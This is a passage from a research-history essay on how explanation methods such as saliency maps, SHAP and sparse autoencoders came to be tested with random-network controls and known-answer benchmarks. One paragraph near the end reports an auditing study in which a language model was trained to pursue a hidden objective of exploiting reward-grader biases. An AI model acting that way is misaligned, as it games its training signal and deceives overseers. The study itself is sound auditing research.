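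Studies with people are rarer still, although the most dramatic estimate is too low. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms like "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, contained a study with people. The search would have missed any such study whose title and abstract used none of the listed terms. This probably explains much of the gap between 0.7% and the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found at leading conferences, though the wider database may also contain weaker papers.

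User studies are slow and expensive, which is enough to explain why they are rare. The randomisation tests are a better test of the hypothesis because they are quick and inexpensive. With $t$ as small as a few weeks, they were worth running unless $p$ or $c$ was very low.

### What users of the methods reward

Part of the credit for a method comes from people outside research who adopt it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Most of them (24 people) had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. The respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method:

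| Reason for choosing the method | Share of 34 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |

Eight of the 34 had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it from what they expected to see. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 15 said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately.

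If this is typical, researchers gain more users by releasing clear code than by passing a test, and a method that fails a test loses few users. The survey's 34 respondents are too few to show how typical it is, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who liked the methods may have been more likely to respond. The survey also took place long after 2018. Users in 2015 had fewer test results to go by, so rigour is unlikely to have influenced their choices more, but this is a guess.

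### Reviews of two tests and a method

NeurIPS has published the reviews of both well-known tests from 2018. The randomisation paper, which showed that some saliency maps hardly change when the network's weights are random, had three reviewers. One called the tests valid, intuitive and easy to carry out, but placed the paper "marginally below acceptance" because it relied too much on looking at pictures and did not discuss why the methods had failed. Another gave it a 7 but would not have fought hard against a rejection. The third asked for more methods and raised the score to 8 after receiving them, along with some results on ImageNet.

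Most of the reviewers' complaints about Adebayo and colleagues' paper were technical, and several were good. None of the reviewers objected that a test was worth less than a method. The second reviewer noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, so its map should be blank wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, but in one corner it wasn't. An error there would cast doubt on the result for guided Grad-CAM, but not for guided backpropagation.

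The third reviewer anticipated later criticism about the special role of black pixels and about edges in the maps of simple convolutional networks. The reviewer also questioned the label test, because the features that help a network memorise an image with a wrong label might be the same ones that help it recognise the image. If so, a faithful map need not change much.

Remove-and-retrain had a rougher reception. Hooker and colleagues had found that three popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random, and one reviewer wrote that the work's significance was "severely hampered by the negative results". The reviewer would change the score only if a repaired version of the test showed some empirical value. Of everything in these records, this review comes closest to the attitude the hypothesis predicts.

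The objection was partly reasonable, however. When a test gives nearly every method the same score, the methods may be equally bad, or the test may be unable to tell them apart. The reviewer suspected the second and suggested that remove-and-retrain might favour coarse maps over fine-grained ones, whatever their quality. Song and colleagues later found something very similar with random rectangles and blurred maps. After talking to the other reviewers, the reviewer raised the rating but kept the objection.

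Another reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues asked what the test measures, given that it trains new networks. The reviewer gave the example of a network that looks only at a decoy in the corner of the picture, while the digit in the middle carries the same information. This is the problem of duplicate features again. The reviewer still called the idea simple, original and clever.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which became one of the most popular explanation methods. In one of the three reviews NeurIPS published, the reviewer listed an incorrect algorithm, an incomplete proof, a missing comparison with LIME, and case studies "chosen to favor SHAP". The reviewer still recommended acceptance because the theory was new and sound and the main procedure needed far fewer runs of the model than the older way of estimating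 Shapley values.

That reviewer found the error in the algorithm with a small test whose correct answer could be worked out by hand. The algorithm was supposed to divide credit for the function $\max(a, b)$. In the test, $a = 10$ and $b = 6$, with reference values of 9 and 0. The function goes from 9 at the reference to 10 at the input, so there is one unit of credit to divide. Switching $a$ from 9 to 10 raises the maximum by 1 whether or not $b$ has changed, and switching $b$ from 0 to 6 never affects it. The correct scores are therefore 1 and 0, but the algorithm gave $b$ a score of 3. Lundberg and Lee had apparently checked only cases where all inputs had the same reference value. After their response, the reviewer wrote that they had corrected the problems.

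A second reviewer proposed that SHAP should return the model itself when the model is already simple enough to read, and worried that it wouldn't. For example, in a weighted sum of features that are 0 or 1, a feature that is 1 and has an average of 0.5 gets a score of only half its weight. That score is correct, because SHAP measures the difference from an average case. The reviewer was proposing the same kind of check that Olden and colleagues had run in ecology in 2004, but it came up in a single sentence. None of the three reviewers made acceptance depend on showing that SHAP could recover what a trained network was known to use.

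In these three cases, one reviewer backed a method despite errors, while another wanted to reject a test in which they had found no error. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. But different people wrote the reviews in different years, and SHAP, unlike the tests, came with a theorem.

The reviewers also wanted the tests to produce something others could readily use. One thought the randomisation paper should present its approach as a single named metric that other papers could cite and optimise. Another wanted a recommendation of which methods to use. A reviewer of remove-and-retrain suggested reducing it to one number for more impact. If a test gets credit mainly when people can use it to advertise their own methods, a pass-or-fail test like the randomisation test is at a disadvantage, because it can expose bad methods but not identify the best.

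These records cannot show how many tests reviewers rejected, because conferences like NeurIPS published reviews mainly for accepted papers, and both of these tests were accepted. A test rejected in 2015 would have left no public review, and probably no trace unless someone posted it elsewhere.

### Two submissions to ICLR

ICLR keeps a more open record, and two groups submitted critical papers to its 2018 conference in the autumn of 2017. Kindermans and colleagues submitted their paper on the input-shift test, and Ghorbani, Abid and Zou submitted *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Ghorbani and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The network still gave the same label, but the saliency maps could change completely. Even small random changes had some effect.

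(A fragile map is not necessarily unfaithful. If the network's gradient really does change sharply between two nearly identical images, a correct gradient map has to change too. A doctor reading the map would want to know about the instability either way.)

Neither paper appears among the 337 accepted papers listed in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*. The list doesn't show whether the conference rejected them, moved them to its workshop track, or made no decision because the groups had withdrawn them. Both also went to workshops at NeurIPS in December 2017, where Kindermans and colleagues presented the input-shift test. Ghorbani and colleagues published the final version of their paper at another large conference, AAAI, in July 2019.

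*Learning how to explain neural networks*, however, is on the list. It introduces PatternNet and PatternAttribution, and most of the people behind it also worked on the input-shift test. The group sent both the method and the test to the same conference, but only the method appeared in the main programme. Someone looking for a bias against tests could easily cite this comparison.

Luck could easily account for it. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview*, the conference received 1,013 submissions, so it accepted almost exactly a third. If the decisions were random, the chance that two given papers both missed out would be

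$$\left(1 - \frac{337}{1013}\right)^2 \approx 0.45$$

Conferences rejected method papers too. The review data hosted by Hugging Face include *Fixing Weight Decay Regularization in Adam*, which proposed a small change to a popular training algorithm. Reviewers scored it 7, 4 and 8, but the conference found the presentation misleading and rejected the paper mainly for that reason. The method, now called AdamW, later became a standard way of training large language models.

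The same conference also accepted papers that evaluated existing work. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues compared gradient-based saliency methods in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, and proposed a new measure for them. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed that a well-tuned older type of language model could beat its supposed successors. Other accepted papers dealt with evaluating image generators and methods for making decisions under uncertainty. By early 2018, at least, a paper without a new method had a real chance of acceptance at ICLR.

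Because ICLR's record includes rejected papers, someone could sort several years of submissions into methods and tests and compare their acceptance rates. This would measure $p$ directly, though only for researchers who thought a test worth submitting.

### Missing evaluation in other fields

Weak evaluation in computer science is much older than saliency maps. *Experimental Evaluation in Computer Science* (Tichy, Lukowicz and colleagues, 1995) examined more than 400 research articles. In a random sample from one publisher, 40% of the articles whose claims needed experimental support had none. The share was more than half in software engineering journals, but only 12% in *Neural Computation*, a neural networks journal included for comparison.

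*A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1996) examined 190 articles from 1993 and 1994. Of these, 29% did not test the new algorithm on any realistic problem, only 8% reported results on more than one problem with real data, and a third contained no quantitative comparison with an existing algorithm. By these standards, the 33% of explanation methods with only anecdotal support is not exceptional. The categories differ, so the exact numbers should not be compared closely, but whatever lets researchers publish without adequate tests was not specific to saliency research.

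Similar delays occurred in three other areas of machine learning, where new methods accumulated for years before someone compared them under equal conditions.

Generative adversarial networks produce images by training one network to make them and another to spot the fakes. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared several versions using the same tuning budget and found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the original. In deep reinforcement learning, networks learn from rewards by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random numbers. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. *A Metric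 Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that four years of supposedly large gains had been marginal at best.

| Area | Early landmark | Sceptical re-evaluation | Months between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative adversarial networks | Jun 2014 | Nov 2017 | 41 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Dec 2013 | Sep 2017 | 45 |
| Saliency maps, randomisation | Dec 2013 | Oct 2018 | 58 |
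| Deep metric learning | Mar 2015 | Mar 2020 | 60 |

(The landmarks are the first paper on adversarial networks, the first network to learn Atari games from the screen, the gradient method, and FaceNet, a face recognition system from Google.)

On this measure, evaluation of saliency maps was slow to arrive, but not unusually so. The choice of landmarks is debatable, and a different choice could change the delay in any row by a year or more. The comparison also leaves out areas that nobody has re-evaluated, where the delay is still growing, and areas that had sound evaluation from the start.

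The similarity counts against explanations that apply only to saliency maps. Reinforcement learning had scores from the beginning, and metric learning had public benchmarks with agreed right answers, yet both went years without a fair comparison. Like saliency research, both had a steady supply of new methods whose inventors ran most of the tests. But the re-evaluations in those fields corrected exaggerated claims of progress for systems that clearly worked to some degree, whereas it was unclear whether some saliency methods worked at all.

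Adversarial networks are the closest parallel to saliency methods because people also judged them by looking at the pictures. The first widely used automatic measure of image quality, the Inception score, arrived in June 2016, 24 months after adversarial networks. Deletion tests on photographs came 21 months after the gradient method. In both fields, a convenient numerical score appeared after about two years, but a study that exposed weaknesses in popular methods appeared only after three and a half to five.

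Researchers were blaming incentives by 2018. Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) argue in *Winner's Curse?* that machine learning rewards "wins", meaning better scores than earlier work, and that rigour had not kept pace. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticise papers that present speculation as explanation or don't identify where their gains come from. They suspect that rapid growth had left too few experienced reviewers and that weak arguments were being excused when results were strong. They also give "interpretability" as an example of a word that different papers use for different things. These are well-informed opinions, not measurements, but they show that people in the field believed the incentives were bad, and the hypothesis depends on that belief.

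### The credit that tests received

The tests did well once they were published. A March 2026 ranking by Paper Digest places the randomisation paper by Adebayo and colleagues tenth in influence among the roughly one thousand papers at NeurIPS 2018. NeurIPS also kept accepting sceptical work. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) shows how to retrain a network so that its saliency maps mislead while its accuracy hardly changes. The conference accepted it even though the summary of its reviews describes its examples as far from sufficient.

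The most successful methods were cited even more. On one undated count, Adebayo and colleagues' paper has 2,324 citations and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper has 32,532, 14 times as many. But SHAP is an extreme case. People in medicine, finance and many other fields cite it because they have used the software, and someone choosing a project in 2015 could not have counted on inventing a method that popular. It is fairer to compare Adebayo and colleagues' paper with an ordinary new saliency method, and hardly any of those can have reached 2,000 citations.

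So $c$ for a good test turned out to be high. If researchers neglected tests because they expected little credit, they were wrong about the credit. The hypothesis is then harder to refute, because it rests on expectations that nobody wrote down. The mistake would have been understandable, since before 2018 there was no famous test of saliency maps to imitate.

Very few people ended the neglect of testing. Been Kim, a researcher at Google, co-wrote the papers that introduced the input-shift test, remove-and-retrain, the randomisation tests and the first benchmark with planted objects. These are all the new kinds of test in the earlier timeline from November 2017 to July 2019. If testing had been an obviously good choice for researchers, more groups would presumably have competed to publish tests. But Kim had also worked on the saliency methods SmoothGrad and PatternNet, so inventing methods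 and testing them were compatible, and a small group interested in testing could change the situation within two years.

Tests did appear earlier, but usually to support a new method, such as LRP or DeepLIFT. Researchers who wanted to publish a method therefore had a reason to build tests, but not to run one that their own method might fail, or to spend pages on a rival that few readers cared about. Guided backpropagation, for example, was tested neither by its inventors nor by Samek and colleagues.

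A preference for new methods can't by itself explain when the tests arrived, because Moshkovitz and colleagues found the same preference in 2023 and 2024. Something else must have changed around 2017, possibly the number of people who would care about the results. In early 2015 there were only a few saliency methods for image networks, and a paper refuting one of them would have had a small audience. By 2018 there were many more methods, they disagreed with one another, and doctors and engineers were using them, so a refutation would have mattered to more people. If this was the reason, the delay was partly a result of how researchers get credit, since they had little to gain from refuting a method until it was popular.

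## Whether later interpretability research tested its methods sooner

If researchers gain little from refuting a method until it is popular, the same delay should recur with each new method. Several groups have drawn lessons from saliency maps and similar episodes that might prevent this. The years since 2018 give a rough idea of whether users of saliency maps and inventors of newer methods acted on those lessons.

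### Four lessons and who draws them

A negative control tests a method on a case where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The paper recommends a similar check for every interpretability method, which is to run it on the same network with random weights and trust only the findings that go beyond those from the random network. The randomisation tests of 2018 did this for saliency maps, but only after the methods had spread.

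Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call for more testing on networks with known answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations, and its findings can be as persuasive as a heatmap. Someone who sees that a unit is active on pictures of wheels may call it a wheel detector. Switching the unit off to see whether the network stops recognising wheels would test that guess, and a network with a known answer allows a stricter test. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos had made much the same complaint about trusting intuition.

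Haufe and colleagues advise researchers to settle what an explanation is about before designing a method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this advice to probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity. If a probe can read the sentiment of a sentence from this activity, the information is there, but the network may not use it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a substantial contribution in its own right, not just as supporting material for a new method.

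### Saliency maps since 2018

Medical researchers still use saliency maps widely. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies. Of these, 47 used an explanation method, and 31 of those 47 used Grad-CAM. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method, four times as many as the next most common method.

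Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests of 2018, and guided backpropagation, which failed them most clearly, is not among the leading methods in either review, so these counts don't show that doctors kept using methods that had failed. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* does list guided Grad-CAM, which also failed, among the methods that have become more prevalent in computer vision and medical imaging, and that passage doesn't mention the failure. But a line in a literature review is weak evidence about what people use.

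There is better evidence that people use the maps without testing them. *StoneXAI-Net*, which introduces a system for finding kidney stones in CT scans, cites a review's warning that heatmaps often appear without any measurement of their fidelity. It says the main problem is that "the explanation is demonstrated rather than assessed". A method that passes tests on photographs may also fail on other kinds of images. According to the overview *xAI-CV* (2025), one study of chest X-rays found that Grad-CAM and similar methods often fell short on reproducibility or on sensitivity to the model's weights.

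People also still confuse finding the object with explaining the network. Some researchers now train networks so that their saliency maps fall on regions people have outlined, and then report better localisation. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026) warns against treating such improvements as evidence that the maps explain the network more faithfully.

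The randomisation test has, however, spread to some unexpected fields. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* applied it to saliency maps from several image networks. Maps that combine gradients with activations passed, but those from a method called LeGrad failed. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the LeGrad maps still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. The paper therefore shows the maps that passed, but calls a pass "a weak guarantee" because no vet had checked whether they highlight lesions.

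The tests need updating when network designs change. Vision transformers, a newer design, divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to share information between them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, says that a deletion test on such a network should block attention to a patch instead of painting over it or adding noise, and that medical imaging researchers don't commonly do this yet.

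Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria published one of the most practical evaluations, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, in November 2026. They trained two networks on X-rays from one source and examined 303,768 decisions by each, on X-rays from that source and from hospitals in the USA and Vietnam. Grad-CAM located the findings in at most 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for radiologists, though this comparison has the usual weakness of localisation tests.

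Chapagai and colleagues avoid this weakness in their main experiment. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and checked whether this helped to predict which decisions were wrong. The network's confidence already partly predicted its errors, and adding the maps never improved the error detector by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one of the two networks, concentrated maps went with correct decisions at one hospital and with errors at another, so adding the maps made the detector worse when it was moved to the other hospital.

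A faithful map could also fail this test, because if a network uses the right part of the lung but misclassifies it, an accurate map will look fine. But hospitals want the maps to help catch errors, and the first test of this size of whether they do so at a new hospital came almost 13 years after the first gradient maps.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The fashion in research has meanwhile moved on. In the 2023 and 2024 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, explanations based on concepts were more common than saliency maps. This group includes sparse autoencoders, which researchers mostly use on language models. Such a model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents a token by a long list of numbers, its activations. A single one of these numbers rarely means anything simple. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites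 the list $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Training adjusts the dictionary and the amounts $z_j$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. Each direction is a candidate "feature" of the model (in this setting a feature is something inside the network, not a part of the input). The hope is that each one stands for something a person can name.

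Sparse autoencoders spread from the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came out in September. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. One version of the autoencoder extracted 4,096 features from 512 activations. One of these features is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

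### A control in the first month

In a section headed "Do features tell us about the model or the data?", Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their language model, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

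They also used a measure that needed no human judge. Another language model, Claude 2, read examples of where a feature was active, wrote an explanation, and then used it to predict the feature's activity on other text. The shuffled model had the higher median score, seemingly because a feature that fires on the word "span" is very easy to explain and predict. Among features that weren't tied to a single token, the trained model's scored higher. A further measure, of whether a feature promotes output tokens that fit its explanation, separated the two models well. The median was 0.74 for the trained model's features and 0.5, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model's.

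A randomisation test run about a month after the method began to spread exposed a fault in the automated score. The finding appeared in an appendix, and other researchers adopted similar scores as a standard measure of quality.

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made randomised versions of each. For their main score, they gave a language model an explanation of a feature and a text with some tokens marked, and asked it to judge whether the marks were right for that feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. A version that received random noise in place of each token scored close to chance, so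 the measure wasn't completely insensitive.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features respond to. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the spread over tokens is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "span" has entropy $H = 0$, and one that splits its activity equally among eight tokens has $H = 3$. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised models. The paper also notes that a random network still passes on some structure from the text, so an autoencoder that finds single-token features there may be describing the network correctly. The same defence applied to edges in the saliency maps of random networks.

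(Heap and colleagues write that the automated scores of Bricken and colleagues distinguished random from trained models effectively. That is true of the score for output tokens. On the score for activity, the random model came out ahead.)

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A different control randomises the autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published three versions of it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). In the first, they froze the dictionary at random directions and trained only the part that determines when each feature is active. In the second, they froze that part instead. In the third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares these baselines with ordinary autoencoders on the language model Gemma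 2.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third kind of baseline is less random than it sounds. If $u$ is the starting direction and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it, then $0.8u + 0.6t$ satisfies the rule and has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such an autoencoder can learn a great deal. The other two kinds also train half of their parts. The comparison supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that high scores on these measures aren't enough to show that the features are real, but it doesn't show that ordinary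 autoencoders learn nothing.

They also ran a known-answer test. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four popular autoencoder designs on them. When feature frequencies were as uneven as those in real models, the reconstructions captured 71% of the variation, but three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Rare features are hard to recover in this test, since the rarest appear about once in 300,000 samples. When all features were equally common, however, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other designs recovered 3 of the 3,200.

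### Comparing the two delays

The table counts the months from September 2023 for sparse autoencoders and from December 2013 for the gradient method.

| Test | Sparse autoencoders | Saliency maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First look at a random network | 1 | 34 |
| Systematic test with random networks | 16 | 58 |
| Known answer in simple artificial data | test came first | 40 |
| Known answer in a more realistic setting | 29 | 67 |

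(The early test on artificial data dates from 2022, when another group used it to try out autoencoders before they became popular. For saliency maps, the corresponding entry is the scored test on DNA.)

Each delay in the later research is less than half as long as its counterpart for saliency methods. Starting the count in 2022 would lengthen the 16-month delay to between 25 and 36 months, still well short of 58. The comparison in the last row is the least certain, because 3,200 artificial features and watermarks in photographs are realistic in very different ways.

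Researchers may have learned from the experience with saliency methods. Heap and colleagues present their comparison as the same check that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps, so they at least had an example to follow. But far more people worked on interpretability in 2023 than in 2013, which would also shorten any delay. With only one newer method to compare with saliency methods, we can't separate the two effects.

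The first row also shows that a test can come early and have little effect. The full randomisation tests of saliency maps came 24 months after Mahendran and Vedaldi first looked at a random network. For autoencoders, the systematic study came 15 months after the appendix. That is a smaller improvement than the change from 34 months to 1.

Controls may have since become more common in papers that propose or use a method, and there are now at least some good examples. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for meaningful units in language models without autoencoders, also ran its search on three random networks. Of 175 candidate features, the search found none in two of them and 11 in the third. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) again found high automated scores on a random model, and suggests checking whether the same features reappear when the autoencoder starts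 from a different random seed.

Chen, Le and colleagues went further in checking their own results in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (October 2026). They used an autoencoder to measure how a short round of extra training changes a language model. Two runs that differed only in the random seed were more than half as far apart as either was from the original model. The change from one kind of training was clearly distinguishable from this variation and also appeared with a random dictionary. A trend they had reported for another kind disappeared when they made all the measurements on the same type of graphics processor, and they withdrew it. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers run such controls, and these three stand out because they did.

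Researchers also seem to get reasonable credit for testing methods. ICLR published Heap and colleagues' paper in 2026, and the ICML site lists *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* for the same year. As with the 2018 tests, these examples leave out any tests that reviewers rejected.

### Planted circuits and hidden objectives

Mechanistic interpretability also looks for circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. A test with known answers was available early for this work. In January 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check a proposed circuit against the program. ACDC, an influential method for finding circuits automatically, followed in April 2023 and was tested against known answers from the start, with two Tracr networks among its test cases.

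Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, a problem the hand-built colour counter also had. InterpBench, from July 2024, addresses this by training networks to implement a chosen circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from April 2025, includes a network with a known circuit, but for ordinary language models it measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. In a separate part of the benchmark, on locating the variables a model computes with, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw activations.

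A known circuit may not be the only correct answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes work on very small networks in which an exhaustive search found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Large networks often have several pathways that can each produce a behaviour, and another may take over when one is disabled. A benchmark that accepts only the intended circuit could then mark a valid alternative as wrong.

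Marks and colleagues applied the idea to a whole model in March 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting the known biases of the automatic graders that score such models in training. Four teams who had not been told the objective then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment came 18 months after sparse autoencoders began to spread, and autoencoders were among the tools that helped. But reading the training data helped too, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of access than about any single method.

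### When an early test would have misled

If the field had agreed in October 2023 to drop any method that scored no better on a trained network than on a random one, sparse autoencoders would have failed by the automated score. This failure would have mostly reflected a flaw in the score, since both human judgement and the effects on the output favoured the trained model. Testing only one design can also mislead. On the simpler version of the artificial data, results for sparse autoencoders range from hopeless to nearly perfect depending on the design.

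Saliency research also had tests that can mislead. For example, random rectangles do well in remove-and-retrain. Researchers who trust their first test too much may reject methods that work, and people rarely return to a method once it has a reputation for failing.

There is also a case for exploring first. Moshkovitz and colleagues list three arguments against their own position: existing methods may be too poor to build foundations on, quick experiments can help users before any theory is ready, and deep learning advanced for years without much theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive accuracy, whereas explanation methods have nothing comparable. That is a good response to the comparison with deep learning, but it doesn't fully answer the other two arguments, because someone has to produce a few explanations before anyone can tell what a measure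 should reward. Bricken and colleagues relied partly on inspecting features by hand, and wrote that better metrics would be very helpful.

Researchers can run a control before they have the right metric, though, and the result doesn't have to decide whether they keep the method. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so one random baseline would have taken another group half a day of computing. Bricken and colleagues learned from their baseline which of their scores to distrust, without concluding that they should abandon the method.
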